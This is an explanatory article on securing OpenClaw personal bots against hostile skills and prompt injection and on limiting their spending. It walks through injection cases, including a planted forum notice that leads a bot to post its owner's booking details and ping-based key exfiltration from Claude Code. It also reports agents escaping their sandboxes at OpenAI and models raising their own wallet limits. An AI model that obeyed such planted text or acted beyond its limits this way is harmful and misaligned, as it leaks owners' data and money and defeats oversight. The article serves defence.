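ClawHub responded more strongly on February 7 by partnering with VirusTotal, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. VirusTotal had already detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, as it reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). OpenClaw explains that VirusTotal compares each new skill with known files and has a language model analyze unfamiliar ones. Depending on the result, ClawHub approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks the download. VirusTotal also rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw's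 developers said from the start that this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in ordinary language may not look like a virus.

ClawHub later added ClawScan, and on June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would help with the screening. Each skill now comes with a Skill Card that lists its publisher, origin, capabilities and ClawScan results. ClawHub shows findings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector only as advice, so SkillSpector can't block a skill by itself.

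OpenClaw published ClawScan's verdicts on the 67,453 skills in Koc's dataset, which dates from the end of May. ClawScan judged 206 skills (0.3%) malicious and 25,504 (38%) suspicious. The malicious share is far below those reported in February, partly because the marketplace had grown and partly because ClawHub had removed many malicious skills. But it counts only the skills ClawScan recognized as malicious, not the harmful ones it missed.

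Scans of several marketplaces found similar shares of malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) searched 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, also about 0.3%. Paubox reports that a scan of almost 900,000 skills by May found more than 3,000 malicious ones. These numbers have the same weakness.

SkillSpector probably does more to warn owners about risky access than to catch malware. It flagged 49% of all skills on ClawHub but only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. SkillSpector's warnings can still be useful, since a skill can be dangerous without containing malware.

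Some harmful skills passed the screening. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported ones in three marketplaces, including ClawHub, that claim to check for security problems. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five still available on ClawHub. They included letssendit, money-radar and two supposed trading assistants that installed malware in much the same way as the ClawHavoc skills. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers' accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

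ClawHub showed a "Suspicious" warning on letssendit in March, April and May, so Unit 42's statement that every one of these cases passed existing detection tools isn't quite right. Owners could still install the skill despite the warning. The April review noted a fairly minor problem, that the listing didn't declare an access key the skill needed. It found the instructions consistent with the skill's stated purpose, even though that purpose was to have bots send money to an address the operator supplied.

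Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it checked, so its five cases don't show how often the screening fails. They also date from before NVIDIA joined, and SkillSpector might have flagged some of them. But in August, Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public marketplaces that file scanners had missed. The marketplace skills.sh removed the ones identified there, but people who had already installed them had to delete their copies themselves.

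## Restricting what the bot can read, run and send

No scanner catches every harmful skill or game message, so hostile text will probably reach the model eventually. The damage then depends on whether the model acts on it and what the surrounding software lets the model do.

### How often attacks get past the model

Newer models are much harder to fool than older ones. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a crowdsourced 2026 test with 272,000 attacks on AI agents in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

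These are rates per attack, and an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model | One attempt (measured) | 10 attempts (calculated) | 100 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
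| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

An opponent in PROMPTWARS gets 10 or 20 attempts in a single match. A bot that reads a forum can face more than that over time. If it reads 500 posts a day and 1.48% of them are malicious, the share that Cheong and colleagues found on Moltbook, it will read about a hundred malicious posts in two weeks. Many of those would be ordinary scam advertisements, which are less dangerous than a serious attempt.

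Real attempts aren't independent. A message that fails against a model once will probably fail again if it is sent unchanged, and some bots are easier to attack than others. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds against 5% of bots and none succeed against the rest. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but a hundred attempts on every bot would compromise only about 5% of them, rather than the 39% expected if attempts were independent. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula suggests. OpenClaw mentions published success rates above 80% against the best defenses once the attacker adapts to them.

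An attacker who doesn't care which bot he fools only needs to try each one once. If he sends a message to 10,000 bots and it has a 0.5% chance of working on each, he can expect about 50 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

A low success rate in one test also doesn't mean that other kinds of attack will fail. Only 1.0% of the crowdsourced attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about 80% of MemGhost's emails worked during scheduled checks. MemGhost's attacks had been refined beforehand, and models may be less likely to treat saving a false fact as harmful than stealing a file.

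All four models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may be more resistant. But the test doesn't count cases where the agent did the harmful thing openly, even though an owner who learns about a payment right after it happens has still lost the money.

OpenClaw's developers recommend using the strongest available model for any bot that has tools, as the first and easiest layer of protection. For anything the owner can't risk losing, they recommend restrictions that the software enforces regardless of the model's output.

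### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two security organizations, goes further and argues that security shouldn't rely on the model behaving well at all. Just as an operating system decides whether a program may open a file, software outside the model should check every action before it happens, against rules that a web page or an email can't change.

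The paper proposes three mechanisms for this, and each has an unsolved problem.

The first is a strict separation of instructions from data, like the one databases use. Nobody has a method that guarantees this for a language model, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always find ways around training. Even perfect separation wouldn't be enough, because if a web page gives the wrong phone number for a plumber, a bot that treats the page only as data will still call the wrong person.

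The second is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. This works fairly well on phones because most apps have a fixed purpose, so the developer of a flashlight app can declare in advance what it needs. But a personal bot gets a new task with every message. To find out whether the plumber has replied, it has to read email but not send any, and the next task may require sending but not reading. Someone or something has to work out the right permissions from the owner's words, and an instruction such as "don't share anything sensitive" doesn't define "sensitive". Another language model could decide, but an attacker could try to fool that model too.

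OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), points out that a valid login credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

The third mechanism, information flow control, restricts where data can go after the bot has read it. The software labels data with its source and checks the labels before anything leaves. A bot could then use its owner's address to find a nearby dentist, but couldn't post the address on a forum. But a model mixes everything in its prompt, so the software can't tell which source influenced a particular sentence and, for safety, has to assume that all of them did. After a few hours of work, everything the bot writes may count as both private and untrusted, and the software will block most of it.

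The simple rule against sending email that Das and colleagues tested stopped every attack, but it also kept the bot from completing more than a quarter of its harmless tasks. Exceptions can restore some of the bot's usefulness. For example, an owner might approve sending her address to one restaurant. But deciding which exceptions are safe is an old problem in computer security that nobody has fully solved.

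As evidence, the paper analyzes eleven real attacks on AI agents and classifies all of them as failures to control the flow of information. In one, an attacker used a document or website to plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Either keeping outside text out of the memory or preventing the app from contacting arbitrary servers would have stopped this attack.

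The researchers did this analysis in hindsight, on attacks they selected, and didn't test their mechanisms on a working bot. They make a strong case against relying on the model alone, but it is less certain how well the alternative would work, since they say it requires solving the open problems first.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can already apply a simpler rule, which Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, a bot should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

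- A: It processes untrusted content.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the bot shouldn't work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions that do harm without leaking data.

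Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner. To remove A, the developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders. To remove B, the developer can keep it away from real private data, for example by running it in a test environment. To remove C, the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

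A bot can also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could look up train times on the open web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the owner's files. The switch has to be one-way because the text from the web stays in the prompt.

Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta also acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. An owner who gets forty approval requests a day will probably stop reading them. Approval is more useful if requests are rare and show exactly what the bot will send and to whom.

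Memory is a bigger gap, at least for personal bots. The rule applies to a single session, on the assumption that each new one starts without untrusted content. But a bot's notes can carry a false fact from a forum visit into a later session in which the bot has access to the mailbox and can send email. That session appears to have only B and C. To apply the rule properly, the developer would have to count any memory from an untrusted session as untrusted content.

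Trusted senders aren't completely safe either, since a friend can forward a hostile newsletter. Meta also doesn't claim that the rule prevents the bot's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer.

### Who can write to the bot

OpenClaw's settings let an owner restrict all three properties, but many of the restrictions are off until the owner turns them on.

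Most of OpenClaw's contact restrictions are on by default. According to its *Security* overview, a stranger who sends the bot a direct message on most chat channels gets a pairing code. *Access control and allowlists* explains that the code expires after an hour and that the bot processes nothing from this person until the owner approves them. An owner can instead use an allowlist, which names the only people who may write to the bot and gives others no way to request access. The bot is open to everyone only if the owner deliberately changes its settings. For group chats, the owner chooses which groups the bot accepts, and the bot usually responds only when someone mentions it. On a few workplace chat services, however, OpenClaw trusts all members of the workspace by default.

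These settings would have stopped the testers who talked to Ash and Jarvis as strangers on Discord. But they control only who can start a conversation with the bot, so a stranger's words can still get into the prompt. If an approved friend replies to someone else's message, OpenClaw by default shows the model the quoted text, whoever wrote it. A stricter setting filters out quotes and earlier messages from people who aren't approved. The contact check doesn't apply to web pages, forum posts or emails that the bot reads as part of a task.

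OpenClaw can also change which tools the bot can use depending on who sent the current message. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* warns that this doesn't remove untrusted text from the rest of the prompt. If the owner asks for a summary of a group chat in which a stranger has planted an instruction, the bot reads that instruction with all the owner's tools available, because the request came from the owner.

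By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session so that an owner can continue a conversation when she switches from phone to laptop. If her brother can also message the bot, his messages go into the same conversation, and the bot could mention her plans to him. One setting gives each person a separate session, and OpenClaw's built-in security audit recommends it when it detects more than one person.

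### Which tools the bot can use

Removing a tool is the most dependable restriction. A bot without a tool for running commands can't run them, no matter how convincing the text it reads is.

OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends denying four tools to any bot that handles untrusted content. One reads OpenClaw's configuration, which can contain secrets, and another creates scheduled jobs that continue after the chat ends. The other two start additional agents and send messages to other sessions. The owner has to add these tools to a deny list. OpenClaw always restricts the configuration and scheduling tools to the owner, but that restriction doesn't protect against a hostile post the bot reads while working on the owner's request.

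By default, a bot with the messaging tool can send messages from one chat service to another, so an instruction it reads in a web chat could lead to a post on Discord. The owner can limit the bot's messages to the current conversation. The default permissions also let a bot request lasting changes to OpenClaw's configuration, and OpenClaw makes the allowed changes without asking the owner. In a session with restricted permissions, a person has to approve them.

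OpenClaw offers a much stricter set of settings for owners who want to start with few tools and add more as needed. These settings let the bot exchange messages but block commands, file access, scheduled jobs and contact with other agents. This removes most of the abilities an attacker could misuse, but the bot can no longer do most of what people want a personal bot for.

An allowlist of tools is unsafe if an attacker can misuse any tool on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it allowed "ping", presumably because ping was seen only as a way to check whether a computer is reachable. To ping a website, a computer first looks up the website's name, and the lookup reaches a server that the website's operator can control.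 Hidden text in a code file could therefore make the agent read a secret key and ping a name that contained it, which would send the key to the attacker's server.

### Sandboxes and network access

A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a bot's actions away from the owner's files, accounts and network. According to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, sandboxing is off by default, so the bot's commands normally run directly on the owner's machine.

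The standard sandbox is fairly strict once the owner turns it on. Programs inside it have no network access and can't see the bot's usual workspace. OpenClaw also blocks certain folders from being connected to it, including those where people usually keep login keys for other computers. The sandbox would contain most of the damage if the bot ran a malicious command like those in the ClawHavoc skills, but it wouldn't help if the bot persuaded its owner to run the command herself.

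One mode sandboxes every session except the main one. Group chats run in separate sessions, so this mode covers them, but by default the main session also handles direct messages and heartbeats. If the heartbeat fetches forum posts, the bot reads strangers' text in the one session without a sandbox. An owner who connects a bot to a forum should therefore choose the mode that covers all sessions.

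Owners can also run all of OpenClaw inside a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. This protects the rest of the computer, but the ready-made containers accept connections from the network by default, while a normal installation accepts them only from the same computer. Owners who use one need to make sure it requires a login.

A bot that plays online games needs network access, but with unrestricted access it can send data anywhere. A site allowlist is a compromise that lets the bot connect only to approved sites. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026) describes NemoClaw, the company's sandbox for OpenClaw, which blocks every connection that isn't on a list. A rule can specify the site, the page, the program that may connect and the type of request, so an owner could let a bot read a forum without letting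 it post there.

A site allowlist would have stopped the bots in Zenity Labs' test from opening the researchers' website, but it doesn't stop a bot from leaking data through a permitted site. For example, a bot that is allowed to post on Moltbook can post its owner's phone number there, where an attacker can read it.

Permitted services can also give a bot more access than anyone intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing AI agents with some of the models' own safeguards turned off when the agents broke out of their restrictions, with no outside attacker directing them. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all use a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to exchange messages and make requests to the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator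 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to specific mistakes, such as letting supposedly isolated agents write to the same service. It disputes the conclusion some people draw from such incidents, that no sandbox can hold a capable model. Its explanation is convincing, but OpenAI overlooked the problem despite having far more security expertise than the typical OpenClaw user. A personal bot's sandbox is safer with few outside connections because the owner has fewer places to check.

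### Skills, heartbeats and memory

OpenClaw doesn't block dangerous code on the owner's machine during installation. It warns owners before they install plugins (programs that extend OpenClaw itself) from unfamiliar sources, but it counts ClawHub as a trusted source. Owners therefore rely mainly on ClawHub's own screening, which missed the five skills that Unit 42 reported.

An owner can add a check that allows, questions or blocks each installation, including skills from ClawHub. The check is off by default. A simple version could block everything except a short list of approved skills, but it wouldn't catch instructions that an approved skill downloads later. Plugins need particular care because they run as part of OpenClaw, so a sandbox around the bot's tools doesn't contain them.

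OpenClaw also applies changes to a skill's instruction file at the bot's next turn, without a reinstall. If the bot can write to its skills folder, a hostile message could get it to rewrite its own instructions. OpenClaw's developers advise treating skill folders as trusted code and limiting who can change them.

Heartbeats, the bot's regular wake-ups, are on by default. The standard heartbeat is harmless on its own because it only tells the bot to follow its saved checklist, if there is one, and otherwise stay silent. The risk comes from what owners and skills add, such as an instruction to read the newest posts. Owners can limit heartbeats to certain hours so the bot isn't reading strangers' text while its owner sleeps. They can also turn off the regular wake-ups, but other scheduled jobs continue and some events can still start a turn.

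Another optional setting starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. This keeps the owner's recent messages separate from whatever the bot reads during a check, but it doesn't remove a malicious line from the checklist.

The sandbox can also help protect the bot's memory. If the owner makes the bot's workspace read-only, the usual tools for writing files no longer work, so the bot can't use them to save a stranger's claim in its notes there. But it also can't save that the owner has moved or become allergic to nuts. This is a small loss for a bot that mainly plays games, but it removes one of a personal assistant's main advantages over an ordinary chatbot.

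### One bot for private matters and another for play

Suppose Hanna has one OpenClaw bot that can use her email, a folder of documents and a Moltbook account. A stranger writes a forum post that looks like an official notice and says every bot must prove it has a real owner by replying with the details of a recent booking.

With this single bot, the attack could go as follows:

1. A heartbeat wakes the bot, which fetches the latest posts. The notice enters the prompt, next to the bot's notes about Hanna.
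2. The model takes the notice for a rule of the forum and asks to search the mailbox for bookings. Hanna has allowed this tool, so OpenClaw runs the search.
3. A hotel confirmation enters the prompt, with Hanna's name, her travel dates and the hotel's address.
4. The bot posts these details as a reply. If Hanna uses a site allowlist, Moltbook is on it, so the reply goes through.
5. The bot may also save a note that the forum requires such proof, and do the same thing next month.

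Pairing doesn't stop this attack, because nobody sent the bot a direct message. A sandbox around the bot's commands wouldn't help either, since the attack uses only the mailbox and the forum, and the bot needs both for its normal work.

Hanna could instead divide the work between two bots:

| | Private bot | Play bot |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Hanna's email and documents | Forum posts and game messages |
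| Accounts | Hanna's mailbox | A forum account and an email address of its own |
| What it can send | Emails, with Hanna's approval for new recipients | Anything, but only to the forum and chosen games |
| Memory | Notes about Hanna | Notes about games, nothing about Hanna |
| Where it runs | Hanna's computer | A separate OpenClaw installation, preferably on another machine |

The play bot reads the same notice and may well act on it, but it has no mailbox to search for a booking and no notes about Hanna's travels. It might invent a hotel, which would do no harm. At worst, it could reveal the key to its forum account, post something embarrassing or run up a bill for the language model. Hanna can replace the key, and the bot has no access to her documents. Under Meta's rule, the play bot has A and C but not B.

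The attacker could next try to get the play bot to forward the notice to the private bot. This might work if Hanna had created a second bot in the same installation, because OpenClaw by default lets bots that share an installation send each other messages. Sandboxing the play bot restricts which sessions it can reach, but an unsandboxed private bot can still read the play bot's conversations, including the hostile notice. Hanna would have to turn off messages between the bots and limit which sessions each can see.

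Separate installations are safer because they don't depend on getting these settings right. OpenClaw treats each gateway as a single zone of trust. Its developers recommend separate gateways for people who may act against each other, ideally under different user accounts or on different machines. The same reasoning applies to a bot that regularly reads strangers' messages.

Hanna can undo the separation herself if she asks the private bot how the play bot's games went and lets it read the log, because all the opponents' messages then enter the private bot's prompt. OpenClaw's developers suggest having a bot without tools read untrusted content and pass on a summary. This is better than passing on the original text, but a hostile message could still influence the summary. Hanna can instead read the log herself, or have an ordinary program pass on only the number of wins and losses, which can't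 contain an instruction.

This arrangement is less convenient because the play bot can't add a tournament to her calendar and she has two installations to keep up to date. It also doesn't remove the risk from strangers' emails. The private bot still reads them and has access to private data, so it needs her approval before writing to anyone new. She could let it read only messages from people she knows, but then it would miss the plumber's first reply.

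If the play bot enters games that cost money, it also needs a wallet, which gives attackers something worth stealing even though the bot holds no information about Hanna.

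## Restricting what the bot can spend

Once Hanna's play bot has a wallet, a stranger may fool it into paying the wrong party. She can't rule this out, but she can limit in advance how much she could lose. Suppose she has 2,000 USDC in her main wallet.

### A separate wallet and a spending cap

The most reliable limit is a separate wallet for the bot, with its own private key and only 50 USDC in it. The blockchain enforces this limit, because nobody can move money that a wallet doesn't hold. This works only if the bot has no access to the main wallet.

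Keeping a bot's balance small limits the loss from a mistake as well as from an attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that a stranger asked a bot called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, and it sent him all of its roughly 52 million tokens. Its operator estimated their value at $450,000. The incident was apparently a mistake by the bot.

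Hanna can also cap what the bot spends, both per payment and per day. With only a limit of 5 USDC per payment, the bot could still spend 50 USDC by making ten payments in a row. A daily cap of 20 USDC would prevent that.

The cap has to be in software that the bot can't change. The model can ignore an instruction to spend no more than 20 USDC a day. A spending counter in the bot's own software is somewhat better, but it can fail together with the bot. Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* describes two agents that spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of more than $47,000 for computer services. Rodrigo Coelho, whose company Edge & Node investigated the case, warns that the bug behind the overspending may also break the budget counter.

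That loop cost about $4,300 a day. A limit of $20 a day, enforced by the company that sent the bill, would have kept the total to around $220. A wallet cap wouldn't have helped because the money didn't come from a wallet, so Hanna also needs a spending limit on her account with her language model provider.

### A list of permitted payees

A payee allowlist blocks payments to anyone the owner hasn't approved. It would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, whatever the reason for it.

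The list is especially useful with x402, a protocol that lets bots pay for web services automatically. Base explains that the server sends the bot the price, the token and the payment address, and the bot then pays without human approval. A malicious server can therefore request payment to any address.

Circle, which issues USDC, offers wallets for bots with two kinds of allowlist, one for the contracts a bot may call and one for the recipients it may pay. The contract list doesn't check who receives a spending approval. If Hanna puts the USDC contract on it, the bot can approve any spender, including a false address from a casino's server, unless she also restricts recipients. Neither list helps if an approved casino is dishonest.

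### Approvals that are small and really expire

A spending approval names the party that may take the money, but that party can send it anywhere. For *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Notre Dame generated 2,130 signed payments and permissions, then ran programs that tried to misuse each one on a test copy of the relevant contracts. In 1,680 cases, a program could make a transfer that broke the buyer's instructions.

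Ordinary checks missed many of these. In 265 cases, the permission passed both an address allowlist and a check of the payee, amount, token and expiry date. One permit named the right payee and amount (285.09 USDC), but a program submitted it immediately and then moved the money to a different address 30 days after the buyer's time limit had passed.

The test wallet held 2,000 USDC, and each of the 90 unlimited approvals exposed all of it. Approvals and similar permissions for exactly the amount the buyer intended to spend exposed about $260 on average. The researchers constructed all these examples, so the numbers don't show how often such permissions occur in practice.

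An unlimited approval can lead to a very large loss. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports that a man asked ChatGPT where to exchange a token, followed its link to a fake website, and signed an unlimited approval there. The attacker's contract then took tokens that he valued at about $2.1 million. The approval would have had the same effect if a bot had signed it.

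According to You and colleagues, a permission is safe to give a bot only if it fixes who gets the money, caps the total and expires at a set time. An ordinary USDC approval only caps the total. USDC also supports a one-time authorization with a fixed recipient, amount and time window. If a game accepts only ordinary approvals, Hanna can follow ClawScan's advice to keep them small and cancel them afterwards.

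### How much the bot can lose

Suppose every payment goes through contracts that Hanna has approved, and software outside the bot checks each withdrawal against the daily cap. The most she can lose is then:

maximum loss = min(B, A, C × D)

B is the wallet's balance, A is the total amount approved, C is the daily cap, and D is the number of days until someone notices the problem and stops the bot. All three limits apply at once, so the smallest one determines the result.

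| Wallet | Balance (USDC) | Total approved (USDC) | Cap × days (USDC) | Maximum loss (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main wallet, no cap | 2,000 | Unlimited | No limit | 2,000 |
| Main wallet, cap of 20 a day, noticed after 11 days | 2,000 | Unlimited | 220 | 220 |
| Play wallet, noticed after 1 day | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Play wallet, noticed after 2 days | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Play wallet, noticed after 3 days | 50 | Unlimited | 60 | 50 |

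If Hanna relied only on the cap, a thief could still empty the main wallet in 100 days. The play wallet can't lose more than 50, even if she doesn't check it for a year.

If the cap resets at midnight, the bot can spend 20 USDC just before and another 20 just after, so D has to count every calendar day on which money could leave.

The other problem is that some services check the cap when the bot signs an approval, because they can't control later withdrawals. Circle counts an approval at its full amount when the bot submits it. A bot could approve 20 USDC on Monday and 20 on Tuesday without breaking its cap, and a dishonest spender could take all 40 on Wednesday. The cap doesn't cover approvals made before the owner set it. For such a wallet, D has to start with the oldest approval that is still open, and Hanna should cancel old approvals before relying on the cap.

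### When the limit on losses fails

The formula assumes that A, the total approved, stays the same. If the bot can sign new approvals on its own, a hostile message can get it to raise A, and then only the balance and the cap limit Hanna's losses. If the bot can also send money by a route the cap doesn't cover, only the balance limits them.

Automatic refills remove the protection of a small balance. If a transfer from the main wallet brings the play wallet back to 50 USDC every morning and there is no cap, a thief could take 1,500 USDC in 30 days. The cap of 20 USDC a day would limit the loss to 600. Hanna should refill the wallet by hand, after checking where the last 50 went.

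The worst case is a stolen private key, because the thief can ignore limits set in the bot's software. With an ordinary wallet, only the balance limits the loss. When Owockibot's key was published, the loss was no more than about $2,100, probably because the wallet held little money.

Some wallets are contracts on the blockchain, with limits built in. Polygon's wallet for bots has a cap for each token and a list of permitted contracts, which the owner reviews in a browser when creating the wallet. QuillAudits, a company that checks such contracts for security faults, describes a related method called session keys. The bot signs with a temporary key that can spend only a certain amount at certain addresses, while the master key is kept elsewhere. Anyone who steals the temporary key is bound by the same limits. If Hanna's play wallet had such a key with a cap of 20 USDC a day, a thief could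 take 20 USDC on the first day, and she could cancel the key before he took more. A stolen master key would be much worse, because it would probably let the thief change the limits.

### Wallets from Circle and Coinbase, and a card-based alternative

Several current products let the bot order payments without seeing the private key. Circle splits the key into two parts, both needed for a payment. It claims that the bot never sees either part and that Circle can't move the money without the owner's authorization. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, claims in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that private keys stay in its own secure infrastructure. If these claims are true, an attacker can't persuade the bot to reveal the key but could still persuade it to order a payment.

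Stripe's Link service uses cards and bank accounts instead of cryptocurrency. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains that the bot requests a specific amount for a specific seller. Once the customer approves, Link gives the bot a single-use payment credential. The service is available to customers in the US and Canada.

| | Circle agent wallet | Coinbase agentic wallet | Stripe Link |
|---|---|---|---|
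| Who holds the key or card details, according to the company | Split key that the bot never sees | Coinbase's infrastructure | Link, which gives the bot a one-time credential |
| Limits | Per payment, day, week and month, plus allowlists | Per payment and per session | One amount at one seller |
| What applies by default | 100 USDC a month | No default stated; the owner sets limits | The owner approves every purchase |

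Circle's default limit would help someone who put 2,000 USDC in the wallet and never looked at the settings, because the bot could spend only 100 USDC in the first month. It doesn't help if the wallet holds 50 USDC, which is below that limit. The limits count only USDC and EURC, a similar token for euros, although the wallet can hold other tokens. They also don't cover ordinary wallets whose key is on the owner's computer, according to Circle's *Skill*.

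Coinbase gives $0.05 per payment and $5 per session as examples of limits an owner might choose. Because the $5 limit applies to each session, a bot that starts several sessions in a day may spend more that day than its owner expects.

Coinbase also has a separate service for bots that trade. On November 11, 2026, it added a maximum trade size and a limit for each 24-hour period, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Another setting stops the bot from trading once the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. Losses can still exceed that percentage, because whatever the bot has already bought can keep falling. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports Coinbase's claim that a bot can't get around these limits, because they run on the company's servers and opening the settings requires the owner's password and a second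 login step.

Emailed codes are a weaker protection for a personal bot, which often has access to its owner's inbox. Circle emails a code when someone logs in or changes a spending limit, but it acknowledges that a bot with access to the inbox can log in and carry out every wallet operation. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested with access to both a Circle wallet and its inbox sometimes raised their own spending limit, even without an attacker. Circle now warns against giving a bot access to both. Coinbase's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet*, however, instructs bots with email access to log in by themselves. It would be safer for Hanna to register the wallet with an email address whose inbox none of her bots can read.

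### Confirmation outside the chat

If a bot asks for approval in the chat, the software requesting the payment also writes the question and passes on the answer, so a compromised bot could change either. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no approval procedure is safe against a fully compromised computer unless it includes something trustworthy outside the bot's control. They built a prototype in which the owner approves with a button or a biometric check on her phone. Link also sends its requests to a website or phone app, but this offers the same protection only if the bot can't use the owner's Link account.

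The request should include the payee, the amount and the purpose, such as "12 USDC to the Tuesday Chess Club, entry fee for this week's tournament". The payment service should take the payee and the amount from the payment itself rather than from the bot's description, because a bot fooled by a stranger could describe a payment to that stranger as an entry fee. The purpose usually has to come from the bot, so Hanna should compare it with what she asked for.

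A shortened wallet address isn't enough to identify the payee, because a false address can have the same first and last four characters as the real one, as some did in tests by You and colleagues. A name that Hanna has saved herself is easier to check. If the bot requests a spending approval, she also needs to see the maximum amount and how long the permission lasts.

Even well-designed approval requests stop working if there are too many of them. If a bot asked before every bet, almost all of its requests would be harmless, so Hanna would soon tap "approve" automatically. Breckenridge and colleagues deliberately leave this problem aside. Their system can establish that a person approved a payment, but not whether they thought about it first.

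It's more practical to allow small payments to known payees and require approval only for new payees, larger amounts and changes to the limits. An attacker could split a large payment into many small ones, but the daily cap would still limit the total. ClawScan's advice to confirm every bet makes sense for a few large bets, but for a game with hundreds of small ones, Hanna could approve a budget for the evening instead.

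When Link's wallet for agents launched in April 2026, a person had to review every request. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced plans to let customers set spending limits and choose when a bot can pay without asking. The owner would have fewer requests to review, but her protection would depend much more on the limits she chose.

### Who bears the loss

US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. This limit doesn't cover payments by someone who had the holder's actual, implied or apparent authority, so it matters whether a bot counts as an authorized user. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act has a similar exception for debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer generally isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.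 The law was written with people in mind, and it's unclear how it applies to a bot following a stranger's instructions.

Banks have an interest in holding the customer responsible. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank told customers in November 2026 that they are responsible for how their AI agents behave with their money. The statement can't take away rights the law guarantees, but it suggests how the bank would respond to a complaint.

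In Europe, banks usually have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorize. Mekkaoui's *Chargebacks* explains that for card payments, strong authentication, such as a password combined with a code on the customer's phone, moves liability for fraud from the merchant to the card issuer. But a customer who authenticated the payment herself has a hard time claiming that it was fraud. Hanna could be in this position if she approves a payment that her bot has described falsely.

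British rules on bank transfers go further. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money to another UK account, up to £85,000 when the rules took effect. It's uncertain whether a customer qualifies if the fraudster deceived only her bot, because the rules were written for customers who were deceived themselves. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026, raises the question of who should bear such losses and concludes that regulation hasn't caught up.

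Cryptocurrency gives the owner the least protection. Coinbase tells users that refunds for x402 payments depend on the service that received the money, and its terms for trading bots leave the risk with the user. However, MetaMask's *Architecture* advertises a guarantee of up to $10,000, subject to conditions, for payments from its agent wallet that MetaMask judged safe. An owner who relies on this guarantee should check whether it covers a payment that the bot made correctly but to the wrong person.

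With any of these payment methods, the owner may have to prove what she told the bot to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a bot spent but not what its owner authorized. Six large banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September that it was unclear who was liable and that disputes didn't involve everyone concerned, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies to secure access to the bot's logs and records of its instructions before a dispute arises. Hanna can similarly keep her original instruction, the approval request and the wallet's payment history somewhere the bot can't edit them.
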